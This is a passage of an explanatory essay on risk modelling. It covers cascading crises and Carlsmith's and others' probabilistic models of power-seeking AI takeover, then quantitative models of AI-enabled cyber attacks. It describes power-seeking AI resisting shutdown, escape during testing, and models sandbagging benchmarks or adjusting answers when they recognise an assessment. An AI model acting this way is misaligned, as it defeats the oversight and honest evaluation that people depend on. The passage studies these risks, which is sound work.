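In this model, doubling the number of lines the storm breaks from 60 to 120 triples the length of the outage, which the inoperability model could not reproduce with fixed coefficients. This model can also be used to test remedies. With eight-hour batteries, the storm that breaks 100 lines causes an outage of only 10 hours, because the crews reduce the number of broken lines to 20 just as the batteries run out.

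An agent-based model simulates individual decision-makers, such as farmers, banks or governments. The analyst specifies each agent's situation and its rules for reacting to the others, and the simulation then shows how the whole system behaves. Because the rules often include chance, the analyst usually runs the model many times to get a range of outcomes.

Imagine ten countries that export grain. The first bans exports when the price reaches 101% of normal, the second at 102%, and so on up to 110%. Each ban raises the price by another percentage point. A drought that raises the price to 101% sets off all ten bans, one after another. But if the second country waits until 103%, the chain stops after the first ban.

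This sensitivity is one reason why calibration, or fitting a model's numbers to data, is difficult. The two groups of countries look the same in normal times, and their average thresholds differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. To predict the result, an analyst would have to know the price at which each government would impose a ban, and the governments may not know this themselves. Records of normal conditions can also lack data on how a system behaves in a crisis. If every storm so far has broken 60 lines or fewer, the phones have never gone dead, and there is no data on how fast the crews work without phones.

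A model that fits the past well can still fail later if a process that is negligible today, and therefore missing from the model, becomes dominant. Gambhir and colleagues describe this as the "Hawkmoth effect". In the better-known butterfly effect, the equations are right but small errors in the starting data grow. Better data can reduce those errors, but it won't correct a model that leaves out an important process.

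### The food and energy crises of 2008 and 2022

The 2008 crisis is a real example of the energy and food systems disturbing each other. Expensive oil pushed up food prices, and biofuel competed with food for crops. Gambhir and colleagues separate the slow stresses behind the crisis from its sudden triggers. The stresses, which had built up over years, included rising demand for energy and food and the decline of mature oil fields. One trigger was Australia's drought, which hit a food system with little slack.

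Russia's invasion of Ukraine triggered a food and energy crisis in 2022. Supply chains were already stretched after the pandemic, and there had been floods in Pakistan and drought in the Horn of Africa. Food production was closely tied to energy, because energy, including that used to make fertiliser and pesticides, can account for 40–50% of variable cropping costs in advanced economies. Many countries also depended on Ukrainian and Russian grain. Over 60 million more people were in food crisis in 2022 than in 2021.

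Neither crisis was widely expected. The IMF, the World Bank and the UN's food agency did not foresee the price rises of 2008 even a year earlier. Some responses then became part of the cascade. Governments restricted food exports to protect their own consumers, which made food more expensive elsewhere. Other responses helped, such as the Black Sea Grain Initiative, which secured exports from Ukrainian ports. Humanitarian funding for food security rose from $3.5 billion in 2008 to about $12 billion in 2022, but the share of appeals it covered fell from 92% to 61%.

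Gambhir and colleagues reviewed the kinds of model used for food and energy, from expert narratives to system dynamics and agent-based simulations, and found none that could represent all the important factors. Equilibrium models, for example, assume that markets return to balance, so they can't represent a long-lasting imbalance. Many models also leave out who holds power in a market, and few include the effects of responses. Gambhir and colleagues acknowledge that this criticism is somewhat unfair, because researchers built the models to answer other questions.

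### What their framework adds

Instead of another model, they propose a procedure that combines several. It is meant for a "polycrisis", a term that Liu and Renn (2025), in *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk*, trace to a 1999 book by Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern, and which now usually means that crises in several systems are making each other worse. The procedure has seven steps, which assessors can reorder or repeat:

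1. Describe the systems, including who controls them and who is vulnerable.
2. Map the connections between them.
3. Identify possible responses.
4. Check the responses for trade-offs and weaknesses.
5. Write storylines of how events could develop.
6. Simulate the storylines, where suitable models exist.
7. Put the responses into practice, monitor the results and adapt.

For a modeller, the framework's main addition is to include people's responses to a shock in the assessment. A model of the 2008 food crisis that left out export bans would have missed part of the cause. The assessment also covers whether people could make a system less risky, for example by making farms less dependent on fossil fuels, instead of only preparing for the next shock. It includes harm to ecosystems as well as to people.

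Gambhir and colleagues rate their framework against eight others on eleven requirements that they chose themselves, and only theirs fully meets all eleven. They derived the framework's steps from the crises of 2008 and 2022, then showed that they would have captured most of what happened in those same crises. This is a reasonable way to develop a checklist, but testing it would require a different crisis.

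The framework quantifies almost nothing. An assessor who follows it would note that fertiliser prices depend on energy prices and that one export ban can lead to another, but would get no coefficient for the first link, no thresholds for the second, and no probability of an invasion. The sixth step is supposed to produce likelihoods and severities, but Gambhir and colleagues say this will require advances in modelling. Their example of AI's spread through the energy sector consists entirely of questions.

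A pilot in Ghana's part of the Volta River basin had the same difficulty. Officials, food producers, retailers and others drew detailed maps linking drought, floods, polluted water, debt and dependence on imported machinery. They found that existing measures, such as encouraging farmers to plant drought-resistant crops, dealt with individual symptoms. But they had too little data to quantify the risks, especially their interactions.

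People who have drawn a map without numbers can make a rough calculation from it if they are willing to give ranges for the links. Suppose the engineers in the storm example know only that the coefficients from power to telecoms and from telecoms to power are both between 0.2 and 0.8. The final loss is then between 10.4% and 27.8% in power, and between 2.1% and 22.2% in telecoms. The highest figure for telecoms is more than ten times the lowest, compared with less than three times for power. If the decision depends on telecoms, the engineers should therefore probably measure the links before refining their estimate of the storm.

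## Step-by-step models of AI catastrophe

Misaligned AI, meaning AI with objectives its makers did not intend, has never taken control away from humanity, so nobody can measure how often this happens, whereas engineers can usually measure how strongly two systems depend on each other. People estimating the risk have mostly split the catastrophe into steps, given each step a probability and combined the results. They disagree about whether the splitting itself distorts the estimate.

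### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known model of this kind comes from Carlsmith's (2021) report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, that make plans to pursue objectives, and that understand what gaining power over people would involve. He calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Power helps with almost any objective, so a system with the wrong objectives may try to gain it and resist attempts to stop it.

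The argument has six premises about the years up to 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
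| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the figure of about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He advised readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. With optimistic and pessimistic values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. The model doesn't cover people misusing AI, which needs separate models.

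In fault-tree terms, the model is a single AND gate. By the chain rule, multiplying conditional probabilities is valid however strongly the steps depend on each other, but the dependence is hidden in the numbers. For example, Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to act as warning shots and lead to recalls, laws and perhaps treaties. Such a response would make both the fourth and fifth premises less likely, but the model has no separate component for it, so someone who becomes more hopeful about governments has to remember to lower both probabilities.

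### Mapping the disagreement

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) tried to make such connections explicit. David Manheim introduced the project and its preliminary model in 2021 in a series of posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*. According to the project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), its members started from a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main "cruxes", the claims that disagreements depend on. They extended it through a literature review and discussions with experts. The result was a map of linked hypotheses, with a first software version that could hold probabilities. In such a map, a belief about how quickly AI improves, for example, can feed into several parts. In 2021, the plan to fill the map with experts' estimates had mostly not been carried out.

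*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive model of Carlsmith's argument, which modellers built in Lumina's Analytica software as part of MTAIR. The user enters probabilities for the six premises and can compare them with those of the reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to assess Carlsmith's report. The user also rates some "outside view" arguments, which rely on broad comparisons, such as what happened to other species when humans became more intelligent than them. The user then assigns weights to each reviewer and each kind of argument, and the model calculates a combined probability.

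The median reviewer's answers implied a 9% chance of catastrophe. A curve fitted to all the reviewers' answers suggests that about one expert in ten would put the chance above 17%, and one in twenty above 27%. The model has no result for a few reviewers because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's six steps. The model can therefore represent disagreement about the probabilities much better than disagreement about the steps.

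The modellers showed how the answer changes with different inputs, but this does not test whether the answer is right. Their evidence that models can settle arguments comes from a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, where a model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan after decades of deadlock. This is encouraging for negotiations, but the organisations were choosing what to do with platforms that already existed. It is less clear that a model can help people agree on whether a catastrophe will happen.

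### Why uncertainty seems to lower the risk

An analyst writing as Froolow replaced each of Carlsmith's probabilities with a range, and the estimated risk fell. In the Analytica model, the median estimate likewise drops from 5% to about 0.75% as the ranges widen. We would not expect knowing less about AI to make the world safer. A two-step example shows why the estimate falls.

If each of two steps has a probability of 0.5, the product is 0.25. If each probability is instead equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the other, the product is 0.01 a quarter of the time, 0.09 half the time and 0.81 a quarter of the time. The median falls to 0.09, but the mean is still 0.25. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the mean, because most of the risk comes from the rare high values.

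The mean stays the same only if the two uncertain probabilities are independent. In general,

E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the mean and cov, the covariance, is positive if x and y tend to be high together. The Analytica model sets the covariances to zero, though its makers think that they probably aren't zero in reality. If a person who is pessimistic about one premise tends to be pessimistic about the others, the true mean is higher than the model shows.

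### Networks instead of chains

Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex inferences, objected that a chain gives each step only one cause. Pilditch's 2022 model is a Bayesian network with a layout borrowed from criminal trials. In the model, an AI needs a motive (misaligned goals), the means (enough power) and an opportunity (the ability to get around human control) to cause a catastrophe, and somebody has to build it. All four depend on whether a workable design exists. The network also represents caution by setting the chance of an incentive to build and deploy an AI at 1% if the people in charge can see that it is both misaligned and uncontrollable, and at 80% if they can't see its dangers.

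The inputs are five starting probabilities and a table for each of the other variables, most with a margin of error. The program draws 10,000 sets of values for every year. It gives a 1.7% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100. If somebody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, these figures rise to 5.3% and 11.2%. Pilditch, who does not claim expertise in AI, describes many of the table entries as plausible placeholders. The exercise tested whether the method could be carried out, and there were no outcomes to compare the forecasts with.

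One pair of inputs also looks wrong. Pilditch gives affordable hardware and a workable design a 65% chance each by 2070 and treats them as independent, so the chance of having both is 42%. But Carlsmith's 65% already covered everything needed to build the systems. Using a single 65% for hardware and design together would raise the model's figure for 2070 from 1.7% to about 2.6%.

Building such networks by hand is slow. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a thesis by Meyer, proposes using language models to automate much of this process. Its system, AMTAIR, extracts the claims in a written argument and the links between them, then produces a Bayesian network with probabilities. The simplest example is a lawn that may be wet from rain or a sprinkler. The main complex example is Carlsmith's report, and Meyer reports that the extraction succeeded.

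Carlsmith's report is unusually easy to summarise because it numbers its premises and gives a probability for each, but a summary can still contain errors. The thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists the premises with probabilities of 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%, and attributes the list to MTAIR's version of the model. These are not the figures in Carlsmith's report, and they multiply to 6.4%, not the 5% that the chapter gives as the total. It is therefore wise to check an extracted network against the original text.

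*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends Bayesian networks for overlapping routes to harm, and identifies correlated failures across several AI systems as the most pressing gap. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues observed that work on catastrophic AI risk typically expresses uncertainty through narratives or sets of scenarios instead of explicit probabilities. Carlsmith's simple chain is fairly advanced by comparison, because it does assign probabilities.

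### Does multiplying bias the answer?

Critics see a mistake here that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith discusses three ways it could affect his own estimate. People may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra step lowers the result. And the catastrophe might happen even if a premise is false.

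The second bias can work in either direction. Suppose someone never assigns a probability above 80%. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, their estimate of its probability is at most 0.8⁶, or 26%. If survival requires six things to go right, their estimate of the probability of catastrophe is at least 74%. Nate Soares, another critic, prefers the second description because many groups are building advanced AI and any one of them could cause the disaster. Others, including Holden Karnofsky, doubt that description because people have often got through earlier dangers without meeting a list of conditions.

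An example with invented numbers shows how the other two biases differ. Suppose a catastrophe requires somebody to build a misaligned system (50%), deploy it (40%) and then fail to stop it from taking over (25%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 5% chance of catastrophe (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25).

A critic might point out that the system could also escape during testing. If a system that nobody deploys escapes half the time, and is then equally likely to take over, the second route adds

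0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 3.75%

Another critic might argue that deployment and takeover have a common cause. Perhaps there is an even chance that developers and governments are careless. The chances of deployment and takeover are 70% and 40% if they are careless, and 10% each if they are careful. The averages are still 40% and 25%, but the results change.

| Routes in the model | Deployment and takeover independent | Carelessness affects both |
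|---|---|---|
| Deployment only | 5.0% | 7.3% |
| Deployment or escape | 8.8% | 9.9% |

The risk roughly doubles between the first cell and the last, although each shared step has the same average probability in every model. A careful forecaster could get from 5.0% to 7.3% without changing the chain, by entering 36% instead of 25% for the chance of a takeover given deployment. The higher figure is correct because deployment happens mostly in the careless world. Changing a probability can't account for the escape route, because the chain stops if nobody deploys the system. Carlsmith accepts this, describing his figure as a lower bound for the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit his premises.

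Defenders of step-by-step models argue that the steps show people where they disagree, so they can debate that point directly. Suppose one person puts the risk at 8.8% and another at 28%. The totals alone don't show why they differ. With the steps written out, they may find that they agree on a 35% chance that a misaligned system gets loose, through deployment or escape, and differ only on the chance that it would then take over, which one puts at 25% and the other at 80%.

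Carlsmith adds that a short argument can also be misleading, because it can obscure how many things have to happen. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this doesn't prove much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) takes up the same worry in a section on whether its long product of uncertain factors is "a trick". The paper tries to make the factors properly conditional. For example, it assumes that a world on course for AGI would face a higher risk of war and regulation, but a lower risk of disruption from natural pandemics. It also applies the framework to 2100 and gets about 41%, partly because it raises the chance of inventing the necessary algorithms from 60% to 85%. This shows that a long product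 can yield a substantial probability, but it doesn't rule out bias in the 2043 estimates, since the same people supplied both sets of numbers.

Some disagreements don't concern any of the steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces a dispute between Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen, an investor who dismisses the danger, to two questions: whether arguments for existential risk make testable claims at all, and whether the story of an AI's escape is coherent. Their opposite forecasts follow from their answers. Asking Andreessen for six conditional probabilities would probably be of little use, much as it was with the reviewers who rejected Carlsmith's steps.

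### The same numbers in a different structure

Froolow, who teaches modelling in health economics, argued in a 2023 essay that people who estimate AI risk spend far more effort on the numbers in their models than on the structure that combines them. They get numbers from surveys, prediction markets and comparisons with brains, but Froolow reviewed earlier work and found only one fully specified structure, Carlsmith's.

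The essay changes one assumption. Carlsmith's chain determines whether a catastrophe happens by 2070 but does not follow the order of events. In Froolow's version, an AI catastrophe is in a race with a complete solution to the alignment problem and with unrelated disasters such as a nuclear war, and whichever comes first prevents the others. The inputs come from a survey of people concerned with AI risk that Froolow ran in 2022, and a computer simulates the race thousands of times. The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI comes out at 9.8% with the chain and 6.7% with the race.

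The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if there was one, in the mid-2050s and a solution in 2060. In a model that uses only these medians, the solution always arrives a few years too late. But suppose the catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and the solution, independently, in 2050, 2060 or 2070. The solution then comes first in three of the nine combinations, which removes a third of the risk. If instead fast progress in AI brings both dates forward and slow progress delays both, the possible pairs are 2045 and 2050, 2055 and 2060, and 2065 and 2070, and the solution is always five years late.

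Part of the missing risk in Froolow's model has moved to other disasters, so the world in the model is not a third safer. Froolow also doesn't claim that the race is a better model in general. For example, the race assumes that researchers solve alignment all at once, an assumption that Carlsmith's chain doesn't require.

The effect is also modest. Lowering one of Carlsmith's 65% premises to 44% would have done as much, and his full range of inputs moved the answer from 1% to 40%. Froolow's result therefore shows that structure matters, but not that it matters more than the numbers. Structure can matter more in some cases. Adding the escape route and the shared carelessness to the invented example doubled the risk. To match that by changing a single number in the original chain, a forecaster would have to raise the chance of a takeover from 25% to 50%. Few people would make that change without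 giving a reason, but they could easily leave out a route without noticing.

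## Quantitative risk models for advanced AI

Some AI developers must now model risk as part of complying with the law, whereas nobody had to act on Carlsmith's estimate of 5% or Froolow's of 6.7%. Measure 3.3 of the EU's code of practice requires signatories to model the systemic risks of their most advanced AI models with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code doesn't define this phrase and that researchers don't agree on what it means. Existing standards are of limited help. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that standards bodies wrote most of the AI-specific ones for systems with narrow tasks, before general-purpose AI arrived.

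A California law, SB 53, covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. To apply that definition, a company needs a way to use what it knows about an AI model to estimate the deaths and damage the model could contribute to.

### Why a capability score is not a risk estimate

Most of what companies know about their models is how well they do on tests. The companies' safety frameworks require certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Touzet and colleagues object that a test score is an input to a risk model, not its output. The damage also depends on who would use the ability, how often and against whom. The following example uses invented numbers for one type of cyber attack.

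| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 130 | 30% |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 | 20% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7% | 40% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 10% |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $24 million | 140% |

No factor rises by more than 40%, but the damage more than doubles. A company whose test covers only the third row would detect the 40% rise but not the rest of the increase.

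Touzet and colleagues divide risk modelling into scenario building, which traces the steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. They find that people working on AI risk mostly do the two separately, and so quantify whatever they have a measurement for. They recommend "integration over isolation", meaning that modellers should build scenarios from steps that someone can estimate, and that the estimates should follow the scenario's logic and the dependencies between its steps.

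An assessment that stops at scores also can't show how much a safeguard helps. US aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can calculate whether adding a backup device is enough to meet that limit. They couldn't do this with a limit such as "below 60% on a hacking test", because it doesn't specify how often harm may occur.

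### Six steps from a scenario to a number

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) try to turn the principle into a procedure. Most of them work with Touzet at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They developed the method on cyber attacks and think it should also work for the code's other systemic risks, but they don't claim it works for diffuse harms that cascade over time, such as labour market disruption.

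The modellers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. For cyber attacks, their categories allowed 560 combinations. They drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded defence site, and favour attacks that have been common in the past. This biases the selection against anything new, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars. Murray and colleagues think the bias is tolerable for a 12-month forecast, which seems a little optimistic because novelty is a large part of the worry about AI.

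Second, they split each scenario into the four factors in the table above, and split the chance of success into steps. Narrow steps are easier to judge and to match with a test. But if experts estimate many of them, each expert may have a different attack in mind, and the product of their estimates may not describe any attack that could happen. Splitting can also leave out routes that nobody has listed, which an expert answering one broad question would allow for without thinking about it. Murray and colleagues split steps until an expert can estimate them, and avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path.

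They combine the steps with AND and OR gates, as in a fault tree, and with a CHOICE gate for attackers who can try only one of several routes. Suppose one route works 30% of the time and another 20%. If the routes succeed or fail independently, an attacker who can try both gets through 44% of the time, while one who has to pick gets through at most 30%.

The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the risk if attackers had no useful help from AI. The numbers come from past incidents, published statistics and case studies, and an expert reviews them. To test the reviews, the modellers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer, and large errors are easier to spot than small ones.

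Fourth, they pick indicators of what an AI model can do. They use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because these are cheap to run on each new model. Studies that measure how much AI improves people's performance would be more informative, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly.

In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmark to the scenario. They see about five tasks of increasing difficulty and answer the same question about each: if this is the hardest task that the AI can reliably solve, what is the chance that a criminal group using it completes this step of the scenario? An expert might answer 5% for the easiest task, 8% for the middle one and 20% for the hardest. The answers form a curve, from which the modellers can estimate this chance for any AI model based on its benchmark results, including models that don't exist yet.

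The sixth step is a Monte Carlo simulation that combines all the factors. Each run takes all its values from one expert, which preserves the tendency of some experts to be pessimistic about everything. As with Carlsmith's premises, ignoring that tendency would make the average risk too low.

The simulation doesn't link the factors within one expert's answers. Murray and colleagues concede that this omits an obvious link, since a better chance of success should attract more attackers. They also set the probability of unlisted routes to zero for simplicity. They warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so the method probably understates risks in which a few extreme events cause most of the damage.

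### Nine models of cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. They range from phishing e-mails sent by amateurs to attacks by the intelligence services of the most capable states. Three others cover data theft, the sale of stolen access to other criminals, and attacks that overload websites. Two cover ransomware, where criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, against small and large firms. The remaining two cover sabotage of small and large infrastructure facilities.

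The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups what attackers do under 14 objectives. A scenario includes an objective only if failing at it would end the attack. The modellers considered mapping attacks on one typical computer network in detail, but decided against it because there is little data on specific networks and experts would have had to supply more estimates than was feasible.

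Experts estimate each step's chance of success given that the previous step succeeded, and the program multiplies these estimates. The result is exact if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones, but it can be wrong otherwise. In the earlier example of a five-step attack with a hidden capability, the steps can succeed separately. The first step has a 50% chance of success, and each later step has an 82% chance if the one before it succeeded. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.82⁴ ≈ 0.23, although the true figure is 0.30. Telling the experts which tasks the AI can solve removes some of this error because the AI's capability is no longer hidden, but the attackers' skill may still vary.

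Two benchmarks supply the indicators. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for reporting them. Murray and colleagues calculated the risk at two levels of AI ability. The lower level represents the best results when they ran their simulations in October 2025, which were 55% of tasks solved on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The upper level represents an AI that reliably solves every task on both. A year later, the upper level is probably more relevant.

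At the lower level, expected yearly damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing had the largest proportional increase. Expected damage rose significantly again at the upper level. The modellers estimated AI's effect on all four factors (attackers, attempts, success and damage) and also reported three broader kinds of uplift.

| Uplift | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
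| Efficacy | A higher chance that an attack succeeds | Above the baseline in seven scenarios at the lower level; the exceptions were data theft and espionage |
| Volume | More attacks, from more attackers or more attempts by each | Largest for phishing and data theft; negative for espionage at the lower level |
| Target | Access to larger or better-defended victims | No clear sign for ransomware; mixed for infrastructure |

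No single factor drove the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. The modellers calculated each factor's contribution using Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result fairly among its contributors. Because the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. If the chance of success doubled and the number of attackers quadrupled, the damage would rise eightfold, and the growth in attackers would account for two thirds of the rise, since log 4 is two thirds of log 8.

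AI seemed to reduce the risk at the lower level in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. One explanation in the estimates was that the AI of 2025 would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other explanation is statistical. The mean of the distribution the modellers used for quantities is

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $10 million, with a mean of $2.4 million. With AI, the estimator raises its best guess to $1.2 million but gives a narrower range, from $0.8 million to $2 million, and the mean falls to about $1.3 million. The expected damage almost halves because the estimator overlooked the worst cases. Murray and colleagues found that this happened in several scenarios, so some of the increases they report may also be too small.

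The phishing result has a different weakness. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI can write a persuasive e-mail, so the estimates rest on guesses about how persuasive an AI would be if it could solve certain hacking puzzles. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, describe all their numbers as illustrative, and advise against using the exact values for decisions. The estimated distributions widened in almost every scenario as the AI became more capable, as one would hope, since fewer people have experience with more capable systems.

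### Human experts and simulated ones

The human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. There were ten factors with five tasks each, so every expert had to provide 50 estimates, giving a lowest and highest plausible value, a level of confidence and reasons for each one. The experts made their estimates alone, discussed the results in a workshop led by experienced forecasters, and then made the estimates again.

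The answers varied in quality. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without having looked at it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The modellers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if everyone has the same information. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were far from the average and still confident.

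For the other scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated the estimates in the roles of five invented specialists with different backgrounds. Murray and colleagues compared its estimates with human estimates for the ransomware scenario.

| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of success | The language model's were within 6% of the humans' on average, and never more than 15% away |
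| Numbers of attackers and attempts, and damage | The language model's were often lower, by up to 70% |
| Increase in total risk | The humans' was much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten |
| Spread of opinion | The simulated experts disagreed less with each other |

The close match in the first row is less reassuring than it looks, because the three quantities in the second row are multiplied together. If all three were 70% too low, the total would be 0.3³, or about 3%, of what it should be. A team that tested its simulated experts only on probabilities would have concluded that they were a good substitute for real ones.

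The simulated experts were occasionally inconsistent too, predicting less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said that it could also solve all the easier ones. But their estimates of uplift stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other when the modellers switched between the two benchmarks. In an earlier test, they agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts. The two groups evidently differed, so it is unclear whose judgements the simulated experts should match.

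Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that it is circular to measure the risks of AI with an AI. In the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the estimator, and its own score on Cybench helped to define the lower level of ability. It was therefore estimating, in part, how much damage a system about as capable as itself could help to cause, and its estimates were mostly lower than the humans'. The lower estimates don't prove bias, since nobody knows the right answer and the humans' estimates may have been too high. But a model may share blind spots with the systems it assesses, because they learned from similar data. A more capable model might also recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and adjust its answers.

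Despite these concerns, Jackson and colleagues would not exclude simulated experts, because so few people understand both AI and, say, biological weapons. They want hybrid methods with human oversight. The cyber study had some human oversight, since one specialist checked all of the language model's estimates for implausible values. Such a check can catch an absurd number, but it would probably not reveal that hundreds of plausible numbers were all somewhat too low.

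Benchmark scores have a similar problem. If testers don't bring out everything that an AI model can do, or if the model deliberately underperforms, the estimated risk will be too low in all nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues expect that if modellers included this shared cause, its probability would matter more than any other number in the risk model.

### Starting from the AI system

The scenario method starts from attacks that people can already describe. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* proposes a framework, PRA for AI, that starts from the AI system instead. Its designers give two reasons why they couldn't simply reuse nuclear engineers' methods. An analyst can calculate how often a power grid fails from the failure rates of its generators and breakers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways that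 no one has anticipated.

The framework therefore divides the system into "aspects": its capabilities, the subjects it knows about, its "affordances" (what its surroundings allow it to do), and the areas of life it can affect. For each aspect, assessors ask how it could limit or enable a harm, how it interacts with other aspects, and what could happen if the system is good or bad at something. For example, a medical chatbot that is often wrong about medicines is more dangerous if it is persuasive, because patients are more likely to follow its advice. Separate tests of persuasion and medical knowledge would show a strength and a weakness, but not the danger of the two together. Checking combinations is laborious, however, because 40 aspects form 780 pairs and many more groups of three.

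Assessors trace pathways between the aspects and possible harms in both directions. Working forwards from the chatbot's persuasiveness, they might arrive at patients who stop taking a drug they need. Working backwards can reveal links that aren't properties of the AI. For example, starting from a rise in hospital admissions, assessors might ask how so many people got the same advice and find that a popular health app runs on the chatbot.

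Assessors using the framework choose bands for likelihood and severity, because there are no failure records from which to estimate precise probabilities. Each band may span a factor of ten or more, and assessors write down their assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. According to Murray and colleagues, the likelihood of a harmful scenario is the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. If each is only known to lie between 1% and 10%, the product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. A range that wide can still be enough to tell a serious danger from a negligible one, but not to show whether a new safeguard had halved the risk.

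Murray and colleagues call the approach systematic but worry that it produces an overwhelming number of scenarios to choose from. Their own method has the opposite problem, since it examines nine attacks closely but covers no others. Analysts could combine the two fairly naturally by using the broad search to choose which scenarios get the 50 estimates.

### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

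Regulators may care more about whether the expected damage has passed a limit than about its size. In their paper on risk thresholds, Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to check this. The network would contain the variables that jointly determine whether an AI-enabled cyber threat is intolerable, including the defences against it. It would output a probability that could trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit.

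Both approaches use Bayesian networks, so they differ less in their mathematics than in what they are for.

| | Scenario method | Networks for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate the yearly damage from particular attacks, and find the steps where defence helps most | Decide whether a threat has crossed a limit that calls for action |
| Structure | A detailed model for each scenario | One network for each class of thresholds, or a single large one; the choice is still open |
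| Data needs | Past incidents, benchmark scores and many expert estimates for each scenario | Conditional probabilities for a large set of linked variables, many with little historical data |
| Feedback | Modellers have to revise or replace the models as attackers and defenders adapt | Not possible without extensions, such as a copy of each variable for every period |
| Stage | Nine trial models | A proposal |

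The difference in purpose affects what each network can calculate. Murray and colleagues simplified theirs to give the chance that a whole attack succeeds. It can't calculate how likely one step is once another has succeeded, which a defender who has just spotted an intruder would want to know. A full network of the kind Jackson and colleagues have in mind could calculate this, but somebody would have to estimate many more probabilities.

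Neither approach handles feedback well. Suppose AI doubles the success rate of an attack, firms respond by improving their defences, and half of the attackers move on to other victims. A model that holds defences and targets fixed will be roughly accurate for the first month but wrong for the rest of the year. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* discusses adding the defenders' reactions to the network, but this requires more parameters and makes the result more uncertain. The simpler alternative is to keep the models static and update them often, though participants in the workshop behind that paper doubted that the field has the people and money to do this.

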